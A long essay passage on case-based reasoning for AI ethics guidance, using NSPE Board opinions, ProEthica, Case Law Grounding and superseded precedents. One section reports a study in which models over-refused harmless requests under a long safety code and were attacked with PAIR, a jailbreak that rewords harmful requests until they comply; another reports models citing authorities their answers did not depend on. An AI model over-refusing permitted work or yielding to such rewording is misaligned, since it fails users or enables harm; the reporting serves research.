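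Reasons don't belong entirely to either difference, because an expert can click a button without explanation and a member of the public can write a careful argument. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares training data to legal precedent, since both guide later decisions. But he also describes how a judge's reasons inform whoever uses her case next, and ordinary preference data contain no such reasons. SIROCCO's ablation suggests this is a serious loss, because the program retrieved relevant material less well without the Board's explanations.

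To test how much the form of storage matters while keeping the judges the same, an experimenter could train a reward model on the Board's decisions and compare its advice with what engineers conclude after reading SIROCCO's suggestions. But the Board has published only about 650 opinions, and even ten comparisons from each would make only 6,500. Christian and colleagues needed more than fifteen times as many to reduce the influence of the underlying language model, so a reward model trained on the Board's decisions might be influenced more by Llama or Gemma than by the Board.

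## What changes when language models do the reading and comparing?

SIROCCO could use an opinion only after somebody had encoded it by hand, and an engineer with a new problem had to encode that too. A language model can read an ordinary paragraph about tenants and structural defects, so researchers have tried using language models both to do the encoding and to compare cases without it.

### Letting a model fill in the form

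ProEthica, a system from Drexel University, takes the first approach. It uses the same Board's opinions as SIROCCO, and Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, describe it as building on McLaren's work. A language model reads the text of a case and picks out nine kinds of component. For the apartment building in Case 90-5, they might look like this:

| Component | Possible entry for Case 90-5 |
|---|---|
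| Roles | Engineer A, the owner's attorney |
| Principles | Protect the public |
| Obligations | Warn the tenants |
| States | The tenants don't know about the structural defects |
| Resources | The Code, the inspection findings |
| Events | The tenants sue the owner |
| Actions | Engineer A keeps silent |
| Capabilities | Engineer A can contact the authorities |
| Constraints | Engineer A may not reveal a client's information without consent |

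In Rauch and Weber's scheme, roles generate principles, and principles specify obligations. States and resources describe the situation in which the obligations apply. Events lead to actions, while capabilities and constraints keep those actions in line with the obligations.

This form has an obvious place for the tenants' ignorance, which an encoder could easily leave out of SIROCCO's list. But it also includes principles and obligations, which SIROCCO took from the Board's opinions. When the Board hasn't ruled on a case, the language model has to infer Engineer A's obligations, so some of the ethical judgment happens before the user sees any precedents.

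Without a fixed vocabulary, a model could be as inconsistent as two human encoders. ProEthica limits this inconsistency with an ontology, a formal catalogue that defines each concept and how it relates to the others. The model must fit what it extracts to these definitions. If it finds something that no existing category covers, the user decides whether to add a new one.

An earlier paper, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), adds a check on the model's written analysis, which has to follow a format lawyers use: facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion. Rauch wants the system to assist human judgment, not replace it. Even so, its aim is more ambitious than SIROCCO's. Rauch and Weber want ProEthica to help ethics committees determine whether a professional acted ethically, whereas SIROCCO suggested what to read.

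### Case 24-2, as the Board and the program describe it

Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on a recent NSPE opinion, Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client hires Engineer A, an environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A is technically strong but unsure about writing, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has just retired. Engineer A therefore drafts the report with open-source AI software and produces the plans with an AI-assisted drafting tool that is new to the market. Engineer A checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

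The Board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A had checked the text properly, but had entered the client's private information into an open-source tool without permission and left out technical citations. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but Engineer A failed to keep "responsible charge" of them, which means taking part in the engineering decisions from start to finish instead of only looking over the drawings at the end.

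In Case 98-3, one of the Board's precedents, an engineer bought a CD-ROM that promised users could design any construction project by pointing and clicking. He then offered design services in a field where he had no experience. In Case 24-2, the Board repeated its warning from that case that technology must not replace engineering judgment, but it distinguished the two cases because the engineer in Case 24-2 "is not incompetent".

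ProEthica goes through the text in three passes, and the user reviews the results after each one:

| Pass | Items found | Example | User's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | State: engineer lacks AI competence | Edits 2 definitions, approves 1 new category |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | Obligation: verify AI-generated designs | Edits 3 definitions, approves 2 new categories |
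| Time | 3 events, 7 actions, and 18 relations between items | Event: client requests AI design | Adjusts 1 causal chain |

The items total 133, not counting the relations. In the next phase, the program identifies two tensions between principles, such as efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time against validating the work. It lists five things Engineer A could have done instead, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Finally, it produces an interactive timeline with decision points, links to the Code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

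Nobody could write all that by hand in a few minutes, but some of the published examples don't match the Board's opinion. The client in Case 24-2 is described as requesting an AI design, but the client only requested a design, and Engineer A chose to use AI without mentioning it. The error matters because one of the three questions before the Board was whether Engineer A had to tell the client about the AI, and a client who had asked for it would already know.

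The program also classifies the case as a violation of the limits of AI competence, and one of its causal chains runs from a lack of competence to a violated obligation. This is defensible to a point, because Engineer A had never used the drafting tool before. But the Board attributed the fault to a failure of oversight, and it distinguished Engineer A from the engineer with the CD-ROM by their competence. A program that records a lack of competence in both cases will treat them as more alike than the Board did.

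These labels are short examples in a two-page demonstration paper and may have lost some qualifications, but a user had reviewed them. ProEthica has turned most of the encoder's work into proofreading, which is quicker but easier to do badly. Correcting a definition is fairly easy when it is on the screen, but "client requests AI design" sounds plausible, and a reviewer would have to remember the facts well to notice that it never happened. Checking all 133 items at half a minute each would take more than an hour.

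Some opinions are hard to extract from because the Board's statements in them conflict. In its discussion of Case 24-2, the Board says that the AI's contribution to the work warranted disclosure under provision III.9, on giving credit for engineering work, but in its conclusion it says that Engineer A had no obligation to disclose the AI unless the contract required it. A model could record either position and cite a passage that supports it. A human encoder would face the same choice but would be more likely to question the conflict.

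### Does it find the right precedents?

Once the model has extracted the components, ProEthica computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By comparing the components' embeddings, ProEthica can show that two cases are similar because of a shared principle, for example, or analogous roles. A simpler system that computed embeddings for whole sections of an opinion could show that two sections are similar, but not what they have in common.

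*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested retrieval on 119 of the Board's cases, treating the precedents the Board had cited as the correct answers. Its structured methods recovered these precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random choice and did better than embeddings of whole sections.

The comparison with section embeddings is more useful, because it suggests that breaking a case into parts still helps when the alternative is a modern method that already compares meanings. The comparison with chance is harder to judge. If the program suggests five of the other 118 cases, a random choice would find about 4 percent of the cited precedents, so 3 to 8 times that is 13 to 34 percent. If it suggests ten, the range is 25 to 68 percent. An engineer would be fairly happy with 68 percent, but at 13 percent would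 miss most of the relevant precedents.

The choice of text the model reads also matters. The Board's discussion describes the precedents it cites, often in some detail, so a description of Case 24-2 that drew on the discussion could contain information from the CD-ROM case. An engineer with a new problem has only the facts, so the most realistic test would give the model only the facts of each case. SIROCCO's encoders needed to take the same precaution.

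Rauch's dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, adds a study in which evaluators with engineering training looked at the five linked views ProEthica produces when it analyses a case, and judged each of them helpful. This is encouraging, because a committee is unlikely to use a tool its members find confusing. But people can find a timeline helpful without checking whether it is accurate. The result also doesn't show whether committees reach better decisions with ProEthica, or whether the evaluators would have found an ordinary chatbot's summary just as helpful. Neither of the two studies isolates what the ontology and the human review contribute, as McLaren's ablation did for SIROCCO's operationalizations.

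### Comparing cases without encoding them

The second approach skips the encoding. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, a method they first posted in 2023, leave every case as ordinary text and decide a new one in three steps:

1. An embedding model retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case.
2. A person or a language model looks at each retrieved case and marks it as a precedent or as not applicable.
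3. The precedents vote, and the most common past decision becomes the decision in the new case. If there is a tie, the closest precedent among the tied decisions wins.

Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks, with 95 people and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. One was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment posted in one of three Reddit communities, and the right answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. The other was to rate a social media post's toxicity from 1 to 5. The right answer was the average rating from either people who had seen toxic posts but not been targeted by any, or people who had been targeted themselves. In the comparison condition, both the people and the model worked from written guidelines instead of past decisions.

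| Group whose decisions they had to match | Gain over guidelines, people | Gain over guidelines, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

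These gains in accuracy are large, and they appear for people as well as for the model. Some rest on little data, though. The people who judged comments from r/Coronavirus saw a single batch of ten. The past decisions also contain information that the guidelines lack. If a community's moderators usually remove jokes although no rule forbids them, someone can learn this by reading 15 of their decisions but not by reading the rules. This is an advantage of cases, but it may have little to do with reasoning by analogy.

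The last community, where members describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong, is the exception. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are tolerant enough to leave most ambiguous comments up, which would give cases less to clarify.

After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave a final decision, which didn't have to agree with them. Surprisingly, in the four groups where the vote had beaten the guidelines, these free decisions did no better than the guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points. So in most groups people could tell which precedents were relevant, but lost the benefit when they were free to overrule them.

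The experiment does not show that engineers should decide cases by counting precedents. It counts a decision as correct if it matches what the community did, so a participant who departs from the precedents for an excellent reason is still marked wrong. That standard is sensible for a moderator who has to apply other people's norms consistently, but poor for Case 90-5, where the precedent about the house inspection favoured confidentiality and the Board was right not to follow it. The moderators' decisions also come without reasons, so nobody can distinguish them as the Board distinguished Case 98-3.

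### Making cases where none exist

Both systems need a stock of decided cases. No board has seventy years of rulings on how a chatbot should answer a legal question, for example, so Feng and colleagues proposed a way to build the stock from scratch. In one of their cases, someone who runs a mobile game company that collects and sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

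They gathered 33 such questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts and showed them five ways a chatbot might respond. It could warn that the question violates its content policy, refuse and recommend a professional, answer in general terms, answer with specific facts, or ask for more information. The experts discussed which responses were appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, they mentioned where it operates, what kind of data it collects, whether some players are children, what its terms of service say, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

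GPT-4 then writes new versions of the question that vary along one of these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they also share it with the company. Members of the public rate how appropriate each response would be and how likely it is to harm them or someone else asking the same question. They can also correct the invented cases.

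The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller complained that it never generated "what if" questions, and here a language model generates many of them. If people accept a specific answer in two versions of a case and reject it in the third, the difference between the versions is probably the reason. Having experts choose the dimensions along which the versions differ also partly answers Arras's question about which details matter.

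The method depends on each version changing only one thing, but the versions GPT-4 wrote also narrowed the question. The original was about legal strategy in general, while all three new versions are about privacy or data protection, advertising rules and user consent. People who rated a response differently for the original than for a new version might have been reacting to the narrower question and not to the advertisers.

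Feng and colleagues describe a process and give examples, but don't report whether a chatbot that uses the finished repository gives better answers. The judgments would also differ in kind from the Board's, because they address whether a chatbot should give specific advice about selling data, not whether the company should sell it.

### Cases or written principles?

The main alternative is to give a model written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers train a model to prefer answers that fit a list of principles called a constitution. Caputo, who compares this method with judging, thinks its weakness is one that lawyers know from statutes. A developer who tells a model to be fair leaves it to work out what "fair" means from its training text, and can't easily predict what it will do in a new situation. In one experiment he discusses, Anthropic's researchers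 replaced the list with roughly one instruction, to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved surprisingly well, but the researchers worried that they had left the model to interpret "good for humanity".

Cases can supply some of the missing content. A model that has seen 20 decisions about fairness has more information about what it means than a model given only the word. Cases also make agreement easier. Caputo borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people often agree on an outcome while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Two people might agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults, one because children are vulnerable and the other because parents have rights. A repository can store the outcome they agree on and leave out their reasons. The commissioners who inspired Jonsen and Toulmin also agreed on outcomes while disagreeing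 about the theory.

His most serious objection to cases is the old problem of similarity. A developer who gives a model a repository of cases still can't predict which similarities the model will follow. Adding more cases narrows the possibilities, but covering nearly every situation in advance would be impractical. He also thinks letting experts choose the dimensions, as Feng and colleagues do, excludes considerations that other groups would have raised.

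His solution is to combine the two. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would invent cases that test them, and the same people would judge the cases and explain their judgments. Where people who started from different principles reach the same verdict, developers could treat that verdict as a fixed point. This resembles the way the Board's opinions give content to its Code, except that the public would take the Board's place. (Caputo wrote the paper in 2024 and has since begun working with the team behind the case repositories.)

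The proposal is attractive, partly because collecting people's explanations would preserve something that ordinary preference data lose. But without experts, the repository could miss dimensions that matter. Most people don't know, as a lawyer would, that a game with child players may fall under a special privacy law. If nobody thinks to vary the players' ages, the finished repository won't show that age matters. It would probably be better to use the public's dimensions alongside the experts' than in place of them.

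Caputo says that only experiments can settle which combination works. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, studying how to stop language models from helping with harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones. They give the example of a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class runs. A rule against writing any cyberattack would forbid this, although the exercise harms nobody.

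They gave three models either no instructions, a long safety code that covered twelve kinds of hazard, or a short code together with example cases. They then tried to trick the models with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that worked:

| Model | No instructions | Long code | Short code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
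| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

The short code with cases did slightly better than the long code for every model, but both LLaMA models resisted best with no instructions. The long code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think the long code made the models look for alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

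Cases worked better when they were used in training. Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on about 500 harmful requests, each with a written chain of reasoning and a response. Training on reasoning from the long code cut the success rate of attacks from 44.4 to 38.0 percent. Reasoning from the short code and cases cut it to 30.5 percent and left the model more helpful. A further method, which rewarded the model in practice runs for refusing with reasons, brought the rate down to 20.4 percent. That model complied with 89.1 percent of harmless requests, slightly more than before this training.

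This supports Caputo's combination, but it doesn't show that the cases caused the improvement. The condition with cases also had a shorter code, which might have done just as well by itself. The tests used small models from 2024, and a stronger model might follow a long code without giving single words too much weight. The examples are also illustrations rather than precedents in the Board's sense, because no body with authority had decided them.

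### Does the cited precedent drive the answer?

In that study, Jin and colleagues trained the model by giving it the full reward for any refusal that came with reasoning and none for a refusal without it. They didn't grade the reasoning because they had found it generally sound whenever the model refused. But rewarding a model for giving reasons teaches it to produce them, and they may not be what led it to refuse.

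A language model can write that Engineer A should warn the tenants because his case resembles the one about the site representative, but it might have given the same advice without that case. The older programs didn't have this problem. When Truth-Teller prints that Victor's reason of fairness is stronger, its rule for comparing reasons has produced that result.

One way to test whether a model uses a precedent is to change the precedent and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does this with legal questions. In one test, a model reads an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case, then chooses which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. Sadhu, Arora and Seth replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. Depending on the model, the choice changed for 0 to 21.7 percent of the excerpts. Across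 all their tests, when the instructions required the models to name a legal authority, they named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers.

A model's answer can stay the same when the name it cites is removed. This is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds because, as Sadhu and colleagues point out, the rest of the excerpt may contain enough information to pick the right statement. If so, the model is right not to depend on the name. A good lawyer would also give the same answer if someone blacked out the name of a case but left a full account of it.

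A second test, on confidentiality agreements, avoids this difficulty. The models were asked whether a contract contained one obligation, then whether it contained another. In 12 of the 30 contracts, the right answers to the two questions differed, so a perfect model would have changed its answer every time. The models changed their answers in only 50.0 to 66.7 percent of these cases. Some of these failures are probably ordinary error, since the models' accuracy on the task was between 57.7 and 76.7 percent. But a reader who saw the answer name the correct obligation could not have known that the model might have said the same about a different one.

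All of these models were fairly small, the samples were about 30 cases or fewer, and the subject was law, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models or to engineering ethics. But the result does undermine the common assumption that an answer with a correct citation must depend on what it cites.

Case Law Grounding decides a case by a vote of the precedents, which the model can't ignore, but the model still chooses which precedents count. When Chen and Zhang's prompt asks whether a past comment is relevant, it also reveals whether the moderator kept or removed it. A model already inclined to remove the new comment could mark the removed comments as relevant and the others as irrelevant. Pascal accused the casuists of much the same thing. Hiding the past decisions until the model has chosen its precedents would make this harder, and the change would take little work to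 test.

Changing what the precedent decided would be a better test of a system that advises engineers than changing a name. Suppose a model is advising the engineer in Case 90-5, and the experimenter gives it a version of the site representative case in which the Board approves of the engineer who gave in to his client. A good answer could reject the precedent because people were in danger and still advise him to warn the tenants, much as a judge would distinguish a case. If the model instead cites the altered case as support for warning them, it is not basing its advice on what the precedent decided.

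## What if the precedents are wrong, outdated or missing?

A system can find the right precedent, apply it correctly and still give bad advice, because the Board may have decided the case badly or since changed its mind. The clearest example concerns engineers' fees.

### When the experts protect their own profession

NSPE still publishes Case 69-7, in which a city wanted to expand its sewers and the city manager approached two consulting engineers separately. Engineer A quoted a lump sum, thinking the city had already chosen him. Engineer B sent a technical proposal and the state engineering society's standard fee schedule. When the manager also asked for an estimate of the construction cost, Engineer B withdrew and told Engineer A what had happened. Engineer A let his offer stand because he had made it in good faith.

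At the time, Section 11(c) of the Code banned competitive bidding, which included giving a client any information that would let it compare engineers' prices before choosing one. The Board held that Engineer A acted unethically by not withdrawing, and that Engineer B would have acted unethically by supplying the estimate, because the city could have used it to work out his fee. If the schedule set the fee at 6 percent and he estimated the sewers at \$1 million, for example, the city could calculate that he would charge about \$60,000.

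The US government sued NSPE in 1972. In *United States v. National Society of Professional Engineers*, the trial judge, Smith (1974), held that the ban amounted to price-fixing. He found that the Board had also ruled against competitive discounts from the fee schedules and against regularly charging less than the schedules recommended. A member of NSPE's bidding committee had warned engineers in a speech that price competition could only lower their fees.

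NSPE defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that engineers who had to compete on price would skimp on design, with wasteful or dangerous results. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, accepted that a client might reasonably care more about quality than price, and that an individual engineer might decline to discuss fees early, but he said the ban imposed the society's view of competition "on the entire marketplace".

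The ruling doesn't show that NSPE was wrong about safety. The trial court made no finding on whether low bids had led to dangerous work, because it thought the answer irrelevant under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court agreed. Federal law has agencies choose engineers by their qualifications and then negotiate a fee. Civil engineers were still arguing about the ethics of bidding years later. *Is Competitive Price Bidding for Professional Services Ethical?* (1995) objects that a code of ethics should demand more than the law does, while a ban that the courts consider unlawful fails to meet even the legal standard. This objection seems too quick, since a rule can be unlawful because a private society had no right to impose it, even if the conduct it requires is admirable.

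Still, safety doesn't explain the ban's exceptions very well. In 1972 NSPE began to let members quote prices for some kinds of study when their competitors were not consulting engineers. Under this policy, NSPE's Board decided in Case 72-7 that a firm could quote a price for a study of clearing snow and ice from airport runways, but not for a study of expanding a marine terminal. The Board reasoned that a hasty terminal study might spoil a later design, while the airport could always commission more research. But icy runways are dangerous too, and the airport had also invited equipment manufacturers and research companies, which could have taken the work if the engineers had refused to quote a price.

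Suppose a city asks three firms to quote for designing a pumping station, and one of the engineers consults a program that searches the whole archive. Case 69-7 would probably appear near the top, because its facts are so similar. NSPE notes on the page that Section 11(c) no longer exists, but leaves in place the conclusion that Engineer A was unethical. A language model that summarized the conclusion could tell the engineer to withdraw. Operationalizations wouldn't prevent this, because the Board linked Section 11(c) to the facts as carefully as it linked any other provision.

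The remedy has to come from outside the profession. A lawsuit provided it here, but by then the Board had been issuing opinions on bidding since 1960. A system could flag opinions that affect engineers' own income, such as those on fees and the dozens on advertising, so that people who hire engineers could review them sooner.

### Keeping track of what has changed

A program could apply NSPE's warning about opinions from before 1980 simply by ignoring them. That would remove the bidding opinions, but also Case 65-12, about engineers who refused to work on an unsafe product. The Board was still relying on that case in 1988.

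The rule would also keep opinions that need updating. In Case 80-1, NSPE's Board considered three firms that had quoted \$50,000, \$120,000 and \$200,000 to design a highway bridge. The two more expensive firms protested publicly that the \$50,000 fee would probably lead to a poor and possibly unsafe design. The Board found neither the low quote nor the protest unethical.

The Board's decision to allow the protest relied partly on Sections 11 and 12 of the Code, which no longer exist under those numbers. But much of their content survives. Under Provision III.7, engineers must still take evidence of unethical practice to the proper authority, and this duty was the Board's main reason for its decision. A system therefore needs a table that maps old provisions to new ones and a list of those that NSPE has deleted.

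The court order is harder to represent. According to a notice in NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021), the order rescinded Section 11(c) and every opinion interpreting it, but the notice doesn't list those opinions. Several pages later, the index includes Case 69-7 under competitive bidding with no warning. Someone who reads the guide from the beginning will see the notice first, but a program that searches the opinions one at a time will miss it.

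*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) studies this kind of failure. Search by similarity often misses the document that cancels another, because the two use different words. In one example, a security engineer asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches her question almost perfectly, but the note announcing the repair ranks 420th among 2,300 documents.

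Bacellar's solution adds a second stage. Write $d \rightsquigarrow d'$ when document $d'$ supersedes document $d$. If $A$ is the set of documents found by similarity, the system first adds everything that supersedes one of them:

$$\mathrm{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \rightsquigarrow d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}.$$

It then removes any document in this larger set that another document in the set supersedes. For the pumping station, $A$ would contain Case 69-7. The first step would add the notice about the court order, and the second would remove Case 69-7.

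Bacellar tested this on US Supreme Court decisions that the Court had later overruled. A system passed if it led to the right answer and returned any overruled decision together with a later one that superseded it. Ordinary similarity search passed 17.2 percent of the time when it returned five documents, and the two-stage method passed 92.6 percent. In a separate test, a small OpenAI model answered questions about software flaws that had a patch. For 39 percent of the questions with ordinary search, and 16 percent with the two-stage method, it wrongly stated that there was no patch.

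These are large improvements, but somebody has to record what supersedes what. This would be fairly easy for the bidding opinions, since a clerk could mark every opinion that interprets Section 11(c). It is harder when the Board changes its position without admitting it.

### When two opinions disagree

In NSPE's Case 86-2, *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, the chief engineer of a large firm put his professional seal on plans his staff had prepared. He helped set the design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check every design in detail. The Board looked up "direction" and "control" in a dictionary and decided that together they suggested he should perform all the work himself. It concluded that he could not ethically seal plans he had not prepared, or had not "checked and reviewed in detail".

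Many engineers objected that firms commonly worked this way. Four years later, in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the Board wrote that its earlier conclusion "should be modified" to reflect actual practice. It now allowed an engineer to seal plans prepared by others if he had reviewed them "in some detail". The Board denied that this was a reversal and called it a clarification.

Suppose a chief engineer spends an hour on each set of plans, checking the main load calculations but not the rest. He has probably acted unethically under Case 86-2 but ethically under Case 90-6. NSPE's warning covers neither opinion because both came after 1980, and its page for Case 86-2 doesn't mention Case 90-6.

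SIROCCO could suggest both opinions, since both interpret provision II.2.b, but the user would have to notice the conflict. Chen and Zhang's voting method would count one precedent on each side and break the tie in favor of the one with the more similar text. It would probably choose the older standard, from Case 86-2, because much of Case 90-6 is about computer-aided design.

A board member would read the two opinions in order. In two later opinions on sealing plans, NSPE describes Case 86-2 and then the reaction that led to the change. A program could imitate this by listing the later opinions that cite each opinion it retrieves, along with the citing passages. This would find Case 90-6, which discusses Case 86-2 by number, but miss the court order on bidding, which is not one of the Board's opinions.

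A board member can also ask whether the change was an improvement. The Board relaxed its standard after engineers complained, reasoning that the Code must not set an "impossible or idealistic standard". One person could not draw all the plans for a large building, but licensed engineers had prepared some of the plans in Case 86-2 and could have sealed those themselves, so the firm could have met a strict standard for at least part of its work. The change may have been sensible, or the profession may again have been protecting its own interests. A record of superseded opinions would show an engineer which standard is current, but she would still have to judge which is better.

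### When there is no close case

Case 90-6 was also the first time the Board had considered computerized design. It had no precedent about software, so it turned to Case 86-2, which concerned a similar question about a chief engineer sealing work that somebody else had produced. Some new problems don't have even a loosely related precedent, but a retrieval program will still return a case.

The reason is in the definition of the task. As Bacellar writes it, a standard retrieval system with a question $q$ returns the $k$ documents with the highest total similarity:

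$$R_k^*(q) = \arg\max_{|R|=k} \sum_{d \in R} s(q,d).$$

Here $s(q,d)$ is the similarity between the question and document $d$. The formula has no minimum score, so some document always ranks first. If every score fell by the same amount, the program would return the same list, so a user who sees only the list can't tell a good match from a poor one.

The scores themselves are more informative, but a user needs something to compare them with. For each of the Board's 650 opinions, a developer could find the best match among the others and record its score. If a new problem's best score would fall among the lowest 5 percent of these (about 32 scores), the program could warn the user that her problem was unusual.

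The program should also show which facts matched no precedent. Suppose an engineer asks whether she may sell videos of her site visits to a company that trains construction robots. The program might find an opinion about who owns an engineer's drawings, but nothing about the workers in the videos. Pointing out that gap would help her more than a similarity score, because she would know what she still had to think about.

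Neither signal is fully reliable. The software in Case 90-6 might have matched nothing in Case 86-2, although the Board found that case useful. Conversely, the bridge firms in Case 80-1 quoted prices to a public agency much as Engineer A did in Case 69-7, and a program would probably score the match highly. But the rule had changed, which a similarity score can't show, and the Board said its earlier bidding opinions were "not pertinent".

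An opinion may also be missing for legal reasons. In a later case, NSPE explains that antitrust actions prohibit it from issuing ethical guidance on competitive bidding and several related practices. The lack of a valid opinion against bidding therefore doesn't mean that bidding raises no ethical questions. In Case 80-1, for example, the Board could still say that it is unethical to cut a fee so far that the work becomes incompetent and dangerous. An engineer who finds no useful opinion can go back to the text of the Code or ask the Board for a ruling.

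### Do the experts deserve more authority than annotators?

The bidding ban makes it reasonable to ask why anyone should prefer the Board's opinions to untrained annotators' choices. Doubts about moral expertise are at least as old as Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates observes that the Athenians listen only to builders when they discuss a building but let anyone speak about how to govern the city. If nobody is an expert on right and wrong, the Board's seven members know more than other people about engineering, but not about what engineers owe the public.

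Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral expertise is possible. Someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. The Andersons take a similar view in *Machine Ethics* (2007), pointing out that people don't become experts in ethics just by making ethical decisions every day.

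The Board fits Singer's description better than an annotator does. Its members know the work, discuss each case at length and have to take their earlier decisions into account. They are not trained philosophers, but Hooker and Kim's doubts about ethicists' intuitions suggest that training may matter less than the time and information they have.

But being good at judging a question doesn't entitle someone to settle it for other people. When Smith decided the bidding case, only 17 percent of registered engineers belonged to NSPE, so it could hardly claim to speak for the whole profession, let alone for the cities and companies that paid the fees. Smith wrote that exempting professions from antitrust law because of their education would be a "dangerous form of elitism." Stevens held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. NSPE could still try to persuade legislators to change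 the law.

Annotators have no better claim than engineers, since nobody appointed them to represent anyone. This lack of representation is a reason to involve legislatures or members of the public who represent the people affected, but not to prefer annotators to engineers.

Annotators might nevertheless have done better than the Board on bidding. They had no engineering fees to protect, and they would probably have sided with the city, since most people who hire a builder or a plumber want to know the price first. They would have been much less help with Case 86-2, because few of them know what can go wrong when an engineer seals plans he hasn't checked. The Board's opinions therefore seem to deserve extra weight on questions that require technical knowledge, and much less where its members' profession stands to gain from the answer.

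Consistency is not enough reason to trust either group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if people regularly think about morality in some odd way, this may show how moral reasoning works or that they are failing to reason responsibly. We can't tell which from the data. Smith found that the Board had interpreted the bidding ban uniformly, and a reward model trained on those decisions would have learned to rate price quotes as unethical with high confidence.

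The Board's main advantage over annotators is still that it publishes its reasons, which justifies reading its opinions but not deferring to them. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts an expert's moral verdict may get the right answer without understanding why it is right. Such a person may also get the wrong answer without noticing. An engineer who read the discussion in Case 69-7 could have asked whether hiding prices protected the public or other engineers, but one who received only the verdict would probably have withdrawn.
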